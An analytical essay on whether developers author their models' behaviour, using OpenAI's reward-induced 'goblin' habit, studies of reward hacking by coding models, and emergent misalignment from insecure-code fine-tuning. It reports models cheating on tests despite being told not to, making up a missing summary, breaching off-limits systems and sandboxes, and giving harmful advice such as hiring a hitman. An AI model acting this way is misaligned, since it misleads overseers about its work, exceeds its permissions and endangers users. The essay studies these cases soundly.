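OpenAI first measured the habit after launching GPT-5.1 in November. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so staff checked it for verbal tics. They included "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check because a safety researcher had encountered both words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. A rare word can still be rare after nearly tripling in frequency, and OpenAI did not find the increases alarming.

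A few months later, the company and its users noticed a much bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI sorted the mentions by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's tone. The "Nerdy" personality had a system prompt that told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others. OpenAI points out that the goblins should have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet trend.

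The published parts of the Nerdy prompt do not mention goblins, so OpenAI staff looked at the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This figure does not show how much higher the scores were, but the advantage could have been small, because reinforcement learning applies the same reward many times. A word that became 10% more common in each round of training would be about forty times as common after 39 rounds. *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which goblin mentions in the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881.4%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

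OpenAI has not explained why the reward signal favored creatures. Presumably it was meant to reward playful answers, and a mention of a goblin is an easy sign of playfulness. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that a developer may have a rich idea of what "nerdy" means while the model optimizes for it in a very narrow way.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions also rose by 737.3% in the Quirky personality and 452.9% in the Cynical one, though they barely changed in the Professional and Efficient ones. One reason is that all the personalities run on the same weights, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely after one prompt can do the same after another. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy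 prompt. If goblins appeared in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 10,000 others, for example, a tenfold rise in both would still leave them rare outside Nerdy, at 1 in 1,000.

The other reason is that OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training data. The reward made goblins more common in the answers that the model wrote during training. Some of those answers then became examples for fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned on them learned to mention goblins as part of writing a good answer, whatever the personality. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search confirms that the data contained examples from which a model could learn the habit, but OpenAI has not said how much of the spread came from reusing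 answers and how much from the shared weights.

Later experiments suggest that a habit taught under one system prompt does not have to spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught small open models to mention goblins by fine-tuning them on examples rather than by rewarding them. When all the training used one system prompt, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under others. When the researchers first taught the habit with no system prompt and then repeated the training under that same prompt, the rates were 72.8% and 68.0%. The first round had raised the rate under other prompts to about 46%, and the second round added about 20 points, though it had barely spread the habit when used alone.

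Zhao and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model's default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions, influences its behavior under every other prompt. A habit would then spread widely if training altered the default persona, but not if it altered only a special character. If that is right, reusing goblin-filled answers as general training data may have done more to spread the habit than the Nerdy reward did directly. However, the models in the study were tiny compared with GPT-5.4, and the researchers taught them the habit outright.

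### What the corrections achieved

Goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers, after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. The change removed the prompt that triggered most of the mentions but left the model's weights unchanged. By a rough estimate from the published shares, mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by only about two thirds if Nerdy's users had moved to other settings and met goblins there as often as everyone else did.

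OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These measures addressed the cause, but they could help only models that the company had not yet trained. OpenAI says the measures made goblins less likely to appear too often or in the wrong place, but it gives no figures.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with this model, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, it produced something that looked more like a goblin.

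OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on April 28: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. Like the retirement of Nerdy, the instruction changed the model's input but not the disposition it had learned. OpenAI has not published a measurement of how well the instruction worked. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wanted to "let the creatures run free", so it evidently believed that the model still had the habit.

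Nobody had tried the more thorough remedies on GPT-5.5, so its goblin mentions are weak evidence that the habit resisted correction. A developer might now limit such a habit from the start with a method that Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026. It adds a penalty to fine-tuning whenever a model's behavior without a system prompt drifts from what it had been. In one of their models, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. OpenAI can hardly be faulted for not using the method a year earlier, since it had not yet been published.

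### The climber and the gunman

OpenAI's efforts to give its models a playful style caused the goblins, though not in a way it had planned. Philosophers use the term "deviant causal chains" for cases in which an intention or desire brings about the wanted result in the wrong way. In Davidson's best-known example, quoted in Tännsjö's *On deviant causal chains* (2009), a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire causes the result he wanted, but he never chooses to let go.

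If OpenAI were like the climber, it would be the author of the goblins only in the sense of having caused them. The philosopher Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, explains that the climber's causal chain goes wrong between his state of mind and the movement of his hands. His loosening of the rope is not intentional under any description, so by Davidson's test it is not an action. The gunman whose missed shot set off the wild pigs did act, because his causal chain went wrong only after he had intentionally pulled the trigger.

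OpenAI resembles the gunman because its staff wrote the Nerdy prompt, designed the reward signal and ran the training on purpose, and events departed from the plan only afterward. It would resemble the climber if, for example, an engineer had been so excited by the idea of a playful chatbot that her hand slipped and started a training run she had not decided on. The departure from the plan rules out OpenAI as the intentional author of the act described as "filled its answers with goblins", but it does not rule out OpenAI as the unintentional author.

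The sheer number of goblins did not fit OpenAI's plan, but not every goblin was a deviation from it. Keil compares intentions to novels, which leave many details blank. Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact of the matter. Similarly, a plan to make a chatbot playful does not specify its metaphors. A single goblin in a Nerdy answer supplied a detail that the plan left open, as a wizard or a broken toaster might have. OpenAI intended a playful remark there and got one, even though it did not intend a goblin.

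Outside the Nerdy personality, the label "deviant causal chain" does not strictly apply, because such a chain has to end in something the agent wanted. OpenAI did not want whimsy in its answers to users who had not chosen that personality. Those goblins were an ordinary side effect, like the warning to Davidson's prowler, and OpenAI also did not produce them intentionally.

A defender of intentional authorship might object that reinforcement learning has no planned route to deviate from. The developer decides what to reward and leaves open how the model gets the reward, as a general might order troops to take a hill by any means they like. Perhaps, then, OpenAI intended whatever behavior the reward signal turned out to favor. Keil calls such intentions "stoic" because they accept any route to the goal, however bizarre. He doubts that anyone has them, since they would make it harder to distinguish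 what we do from what merely happens to us.

OpenAI did not intend the goblin habit, as it showed by scrapping the reward signal when it learned what the signal was favoring. A general's order to take a hill covers surprising ways of taking it. But if headquarters measures progress by counting flags, and the troops plant flags all over the valley, they score well without carrying out the order.

OpenAI also could not make the early goblins intentional by coming to like them later. Keil notes that an agent who says "so be it" after an accident has not thereby intended it, because an intention has to come before what it causes. By providing a command that allows the creatures in Codex, OpenAI likewise accepted the November goblins only after they had appeared. But somebody who runs the command today is asking for goblins, and OpenAI has knowingly supplied the means.

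### Does finding the cause identify the author?

OpenAI summarized its findings by writing, "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". A defender of developer authorship will emphasize the "we". The investigation traced the goblins to a reward signal that OpenAI had designed and chosen to use, whereas a skeptic could previously have attributed them to an internet fashion or to something in users' requests. Those choices were the sort of deliberate act that unintentional authorship requires.

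The concentration of goblins in Nerdy answers, the audit of the reward signal and the parallel rise during training are persuasive evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit. However, OpenAI has not reported the most direct test, which would be to train the same model with and without that reward and compare how often each version mentions goblins.

Even a perfect trace would identify a cause rather than an author. If we found that a dog had learned to bite because its owner gave it biscuits after rough play, we would know more about the owner's part but not whether the dog is an agent. OpenAI's audit has the same limit. Its figures would have been the same whether GPT-5.4 was a mere artifact or an agent with tastes of its own. They therefore support unintentional authorship only if there are other grounds for thinking, as the artifact view holds, that no agent stood between the reward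 signal and the goblins.

The word "unknowingly" counts against the claim that OpenAI intentionally produced the goblin habit. Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves, whereas OpenAI had to search its training records to learn where the habit came from. This is less decisive for a company than for a person, because a company sometimes needs an inquiry to find out what one of its departments did deliberately. The question of intention would be open again if the audit had found that an engineer added a bonus for goblins to the reward signal as a joke, but OpenAI reported no such finding.

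OpenAI's knowledge also changed over time. In November, it knew that the use of an odd word had risen slightly, but it didn't know why. By the time it released GPT-5.5 in late April, it knew the cause and had seen the habit in its own tests. It therefore foresaw that the habit would continue but didn't want it to, like Ferrero's electrician, who also foresaw an effect he didn't want.

Riedl remarked that "We're lucky if it's goblins" and not white supremacy or advice on chemical weapons. His point was about safety, but it also suggests a way to check judgments about authorship. If the same reward signal had, by the same oversight, favored racist jokes, OpenAI would deserve far more blame, partly because any developer should test for racist jokes and hardly any would think to test for goblins, and it might owe somebody damages. But the company's decisions would have led to the model's words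 in the same way, so anyone who would call the jokes OpenAI's act should say the same of the goblins. People may find that odd. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) attributes the obsession to ChatGPT and only the trying to OpenAI, which is probably how most of us would put it when nobody has been hurt. But that wording doesn't rule out OpenAI's part in the obsession, just as saying that a car skidded into a wall doesn't mean the driver had no part in it.

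## Models that cheat on tasks after being told not to

Coding models have cheated on tasks even when their instructions forbade it, and some have correctly answered, when asked, that the cheating was unwanted. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Because it looks like disobedience, and tools do not disobey, it invites an objection to developer authorship that flattery and goblins do not. OpenAI's models had been mentioning goblins for months before anyone told them to stop.

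### o3 and the added instructions

In June 2025, METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated on some of METR's tasks. On one suite of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs, but it cheated in every run of one task from another suite. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan fit the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding each of four instructions to a task, with 20 runs per instruction, and they made almost no difference to how often o3 cheated.

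Twenty runs are enough to rule out a large effect but not a modest one. If an instruction had cut the rate of cheating from 80% to 65%, METR could easily have missed it. METR (2026) later cautioned that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can affect how often a model cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, adds that METR's rates do not separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training or prompting. The ten "no" answers came after the plan, in reply to a direct question. They show that o3 could classify the plan as unwanted, but not that this classification played a part in producing it.

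In December 2025, a participant in a course run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, tested whether o3 cheated because its instructions were unclear. The task, for which METR had reported very high rates of cheating, was to make a training script run faster while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. With the original wording, o3 cheated in all 10 runs. Adding a sentence that ruled out the obvious shortcut and said that o3 had to do the training did not reduce the cheating. A different sentence, warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, cut the cheating to 3 runs in 10.

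This was a week's work on a single task, and one other model, GPT-5, decided which runs counted as cheating. Still, a drop from ten to three is unlikely to be luck. The participant guessed that the warning made o3 treat the task as a contest with enforced rules.

### The evidence from 2026

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for the same behavior in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a model acting as a sales representative was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it only by recording sales that broke the company's rules. In another, a model had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and an automatic check tested only the summaries' format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the check and made up a summary of the missing article.

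Every model tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Adding an instruction that forbade the specific exploit lowered the rate for every model except Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings. The researchers point out that ordinary users would probably prevent less cheating, because they would not know in advance which exploit to forbid.

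Most of those models date from 2025. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, on making predictions from tables of data. The researchers planted a shortcut in each table that raised the visible score but did not help on new data. In half the runs, they also included a warning against such shortcuts in the prompt.

| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
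|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The column without the warning may overstate the cheating. One shortcut was to predict a result from earlier results for the same person or device, which an analyst might do in good faith. The warning specifically mentioned this kind of overlap, so the right-hand column is better evidence that models did what they had been told not to do.

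Prasad and colleagues also used a model to check the cheating runs for signs of awareness. For six of the seven models, in at least 88% of those runs the model acknowledged the shortcut or expressed doubt about the method. However, a model can notice a shortcut without recognizing that it is illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its cheating runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its cheating runs but still submitted the result.

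These figures don't measure a model's general rate of cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested models that use software tools, but its close successor, Opus 4.6, has the highest rates in the table above. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that across 21 games, how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it cheated in another.

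OpenAI's models from the summer and fall show how bad the problem became and how much a developer can reduce it. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither estimate.

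The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI penalized cheating when it trained its next model, Astra. After OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July, the company also built a test that pairs a very hard hacking exercise with a tempting system that is off limits. Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, Sol tried to get around access warnings in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

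The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The explicit ban worked far better on Astra than METR's added instructions had on o3, though the tests were very different. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the exercise might be a simulation, so its behavior in real systems could be better or worse.

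### The argument from disobedience

A critic of developer authorship can build an argument on these results that does not depend on what the developer foresaw.

1. An instrument cannot act against its maker's known wishes.
2. Some models register that their developer does not want them to cheat, and cheat anyway.
3. So those models are not merely instruments.

If the conclusion is true, it undermines the artifact view. An assistant that reads the rule, remarks that the plan breaks it and carries out the plan anyway seems to have defied someone, unlike a hammer that slips.

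The claim that instruments cannot act against their makers' wishes is true only if "against" means more than "contrary to". A stuck thermostat behaves contrary to its maker's wishes. The critic needs defiance, which requires that whoever or whatever defies the wish knows about it. Even a device that marks its own output as wrong may not meet this condition. Suppose a phone's autocorrect replaces a surname with a nonsense word, and its spelling checker then underlines the word in red. The phone correctly flagged the error, but the flag had no influence on the replacement, and nobody would call the phone disobedient.

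METR's ten "no" answers are compatible with o3 being like the phone, but the later evidence fits the comparison less well. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned a shortcut and then submitted it, the same weights produced both the doubt and the submission in a single run. The phone's two routines never interact, whereas everything a model has written so far affects what it writes next. The instructions also changed the models' behavior, sometimes by a large amount, and the models were able to comply. In 42.9% of the judgments that Prasad and colleagues collected, the model had not cheated, and the same model cheated on some problems but not on others with the same structure.

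Cheating after being told not to is not enough to show disobedience. A person who disobeys acts on a reason for doing what the rule forbids. A model that cheats in some runs and not in others may do so because it picks tokens partly at random, and a warning may lower the odds of cheating without the model weighing any reasons. Calling the cheating disobedience already assumes that the model acts for reasons, so it can't serve as independent proof that the model is more than an instrument.

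The critic also has to say whose wishes the model went against. METR, the course participant and the academic researchers wrote the instructions in their tests, and none of them had made the models. Developers want their models to follow users' legitimate instructions, so a model that cheats usually goes against its developer's wishes too, but in the way that a faulty appliance disappoints both its owner and its manufacturer.

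### Was the reward the real instruction?

A defender of the artifact view can reply that the model never disobeyed, because the instruction that counted was the reward signal used in training. If cheating sometimes passed the automatic tests that scored a coding model's answers, training made cheating more likely, whatever the developer said elsewhere about honesty. On this reply, a model that cheats is doing what its developer trained it to do.

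There is good evidence that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, each with one model from before this training and one from after it. In every pair the later model cheated more, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, as one would expect if the models had trained mainly on mathematics and code. *EvalSafetyGap* points to a similar contrast on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%.

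In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in a sealed environment that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui concludes that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked the answers. This behavior does suggest that searching was rewarded in training, but a resourceful model without that history might also search its environment.

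Part of the increase could reflect differences in ability, because some of the earlier models in the four pairs were too weak to get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell how much of the cheating in leading models came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. If it came from the style of reasoning, there may have been no rewarded cheating for the models to copy. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found that models gamed the scoring of simple text-based puzzles without having been trained on those puzzles. That is consistent with a habit carried over from other tasks, but the supposed instruction would then have to come from a reward for doing something else.

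GPT-6 Astra is a harder case for the reply. According to OpenAI, its training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions, so the reward matched what OpenAI said it wanted, but Astra still worked around some restrictions. The defender can say that training penalizes only the cheating that somebody detects, and that undetected cheating may still have earned rewards. This may well be true, but without independent evidence of what the training rewarded, the defender is inferring the instruction from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

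### Rewards given by mistake

Even if a faulty reward caused the cheating, that does not show that the reward was an instruction. People can give instructions by mistake. If a manager means to order 100 chairs but types 1,000, the clerk who orders 1,000 has followed the manager's instruction, because the written words meant 1,000 regardless of what the manager intended. The manager unintentionally ordered too many chairs and can't accuse the clerk of disobedience.

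A mistaken reward is more like a badly designed bonus. Suppose the manager pays staff for each customer complaint they close, and they start closing complaints without resolving them. The manager encouraged this but never told anyone to do it. If the staff handbook says that complaints must be resolved before they are closed, the staff have disobeyed it, even though the bonus explains why.

A reward signal is even less like an instruction than the bonus is. The staff know about the bonus and can work out what it pays for, but a training score has no meaning in the way that "1,000 chairs" does. Many rules would fit the same scores, including "write correct code" and "pass the tests by any means", and nothing in the scores makes any one of them the developer's rule.

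Some models may come closer to treating the reward as something to follow. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The expected reward would guide such a model through its content, as an instruction does. This supports the defender's reply that the reward is an instruction, but the more literally the defender means that, the stronger the critic's case becomes, because a model that can distinguish what the user asked for from what the grader will reward, and that goes by the grader, looks much more like somebody choosing whom to obey than like a hammer.

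The defender's case is stronger without the word. Taken literally, it would also imply too much. A developer that had instructed its model to cheat would be the intentional author of the cheating, but that is not true of a developer that did not know what it was rewarding. Unintentional authorship requires no instruction, only that no other agent came between the training and the cheating, and the critic has not shown that one did. A developer that learns its reward favors cheating and keeps using it is back in the position of Ferrero's electrician.

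### Detour and frolic

Courts have long had to decide who pays when a worker departs from instructions. In *Joel v Morison*, an English case of 1834 about a pedestrian struck by a cart, the judge told the jury that a master is liable if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "on a frolic of his own". An employer normally pays for a collision if the driver went a few streets out of his way for lunch, which is a detour, but not if he took the van to the seaside for the weekend, which is a frolic.

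An employer can be liable even for conduct it has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus, which the company had told its drivers in writing not to do. The company was still liable because the driver was doing the job it employed him to do, though in a forbidden way. Most of the cheating in these tests is closer to the driver's conduct than to an employee's weekend trip to the seaside. The model is still working on the assigned task and produces a result that meets the scoring criteria, but by a method that the instructions forbid. By analogy, a developer would still have to pay for the damage if its only defense was that it had prohibited the method.

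The analogy is useful up to that point, but the test depends on whose purposes the worker was serving. The employer can disown the driver's trip to the seaside because the driver had purposes of his own. On the artifact view, a model has no such purposes, so it can't go on a frolic, however far it strays, and the law of defective products would be a more natural guide. The test gives no clear answer for a reward-seeking model. Getting a high score could count as the model's own purpose, but its developer chose the score and trained the model to raise it.

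Besides, the bus company paid for something its driver did. So someone who argues that an AI company must pay because its model is like a disobedient employee has given up the claim that the cheating was the company's own act.

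## Models fine-tuned on insecure code and the argument from unforeseeability

Developers can expect some flattery from a model rewarded for users' approval and some cheating from one rewarded for passing tests. The argument from unforeseeability depends on cases where the developer could not have expected even the general kind of behavior, and the best candidate so far comes from a research experiment. In February 2025, a group of researchers reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The resulting model also produced text that recommended murder, praised Nazis and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

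OpenAI built GPT-4o and gave the researchers free computing credits. But the researchers chose the insecure code and fine-tuned the model on it themselves, and no company put the resulting model into a product.

### The experiment and its controls

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in full in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Their training data consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone with access to the computer alter the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests.

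The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. It suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman, and that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and the researchers classed coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

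These percentages depend heavily on the questions. In *Nature*'s peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee noted that the rates were much lower on 48 other questions that the researchers had chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single rate varies with the judge and the cutoff score, and can hide large differences in how models misbehave. The figures establish that the effect exists, but they don't measure how often a member of the public would encounter it.

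Three comparisons helped to isolate the cause. A model that the researchers fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so neither fine-tuning nor programming alone explained the result. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but it did not give malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did give such answers, yet it still usually refused harmful requests. Finally, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it, for example for a class on computer security. The model trained on this version did not show similar misalignment. Since the code was the same, Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent it suggested made the difference. Giving an unsuspecting beginner code with a hidden security flaw is hostile in a way that showing the flaw to a student is not.

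Training data other than code can produce the same effect. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue thousands of number sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, leaving out the instruction to be evil. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training data.

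The effect also doesn't depend on how a company trains its model after pretraining. The researchers repeated the experiment on one of Alibaba's base models, which had only gone through pretraining. After fine-tuning, this model answered everything with code, so they embedded their questions in a small web program. The version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers far more often than the version trained on secure code. The exact rate is uncertain because some answers were both bad code and misaligned, such as a line that makes a browser display "join my cult".

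### Villains in the pretraining text

The leading explanation comes from OpenAI itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. The researchers used a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to break these lists down into recurring patterns called features. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a list of numbers that makes the feature stronger when added to the activations.

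From about 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues picked out the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after the harmful fine-tuning. To test whether a feature affected the model's behavior, they replaced the model's activations h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. The feature with the strongest effect made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers when α was positive, and mostly stopped the misaligned models from giving them when α was negative. In pretraining text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the next strongest features involved sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

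Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce its training examples. When those examples are secretly insecure code, strengthening a villainous character has this effect, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Training could instead have produced an assistant that behaves well except when writing Python. Owain Evans, who supervised the original research, suggests in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that such a strange personality would hardly appear in pretraining text. Suppose, for illustration, that a general villain starts out 1,000 times as probable as this narrow saboteur, and that both would write the insecure code equally readily. The 6,000 examples are then no evidence for the saboteur over the villain, so the villain remains 1,000 times as probable. Evans stresses that nobody has a full explanation.

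Other results support this account. In conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report that a base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the conversation labeled it "Assistant", but less than 6% of the time when the label was "User_2". The training therefore seems to have changed a character in the conversation more than the model's writing as a whole. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, and the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Because a reward score carries much less information than a written example, this result suggests that the character already existed in the model before the training.

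Later papers investigated where the character came from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that the relevant pattern was present in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. They then searched a million web pages for text that activates these features, and the results included stories about villains and domination.

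In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) proposes a rival explanation in which fine-tuning on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training and lets its pretrained behavior return. He found that a misaligned model and its base model assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer that the safety-trained version was very unlikely to give. This may explain part of the effect, but it can't explain all of it, because fine-tuning on insecure code also made a base model misaligned, and that model had no safety training to lose. On either explanation, the malicious behavior draws on what the model learned from the company that pretrained it.

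### Repairs and their limits

The effect is easy to reverse, at least on the surface. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. Diluting the bad data also helped. Even mild misalignment required 75% insecure code in the mixture, but only 25% bad health advice.

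In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in the training prompts that the bad behavior is acceptable in this setting. Anthropic's alignment blog cites research showing that this can prevent emergent misalignment. It may work for the same reason as the students' requests, since insecure code that somebody has permitted no longer suggests a hostile author.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that each of these methods can leave some misalignment behind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave harmless suggestions to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another test, they fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models passed the usual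 tests but still gave misaligned answers to questions that resembled programming tasks. Inoculation prompts could also trigger the misalignment later. In a GPT-4.1 model trained on the students' requests, a mention of education could trigger it too, which makes that comparison less clear-cut than it first appeared.

A developer could therefore fail to correct a model and still have good reason to think the correction had worked. Before *Conditional misalignment* came out in April 2026, a company that retrained a model on good data, ran the standard questions and found nothing wrong would have had a reasonable excuse for releasing it.

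### Had anyone seen it coming?

The researchers found the effect by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code to study whether models can describe their own learned behaviors. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, the answer was no.

Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know the result and found that they did not expect it. Evans cited this survey when people on Twitter said the finding was obvious. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange and says that most of these people were misreporting what they had previously believed. Answers given in advance are better evidence than later recollections. But Evans has called it "a little survey", and although it shows that the researchers he asked did not predict the effect, it does not show that nobody could have.

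One of *Nature*'s referees found the result "very surprising". Another thought it followed from a 2024 discovery that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, so narrow training could switch off refusal altogether. This would not explain the result, because refusal generally still worked in the insecure-code models. The referee also already knew the result when calling it unsurprising.

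The same referee made a better point, that everyone in the field already knew that fine-tuning a model on unsafe data makes it less safe. But the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the researchers' knowledge, "no one has predicted this type of behavior before". Whether emergent misalignment was a foreseeable kind of behavior therefore depends on how broadly we describe the kind.

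When judging blame, we should describe the behavior in terms that would have given someone a reason to take a precaution. Knowing that fine-tuning can damage safety was reason enough to test a model again afterwards. Checking whether the model refused harmful requests might have revealed little wrong, but the insecure-code models did worse on a standard test of truthfulness. A careful developer in January 2025 could therefore have noticed a problem, even if it could not have guessed what the problem was.

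### Whose act would the output be?

Suppose someone had complained in earnest about her husband to the fine-tuned GPT-4o and received advice to consider a hitman. The researchers would have a stronger claim to authorship of that advice than OpenAI. They intentionally trained the model on insecure code and did not foresee this result, so on Davidson's account they would have unintentionally advised her to have him killed. Once they knew about the effect and repeated the training to measure it, they were producing misaligned answers on purpose. Even then, they were not advising anyone to commit murder, because only researchers collecting data were asking the questions.

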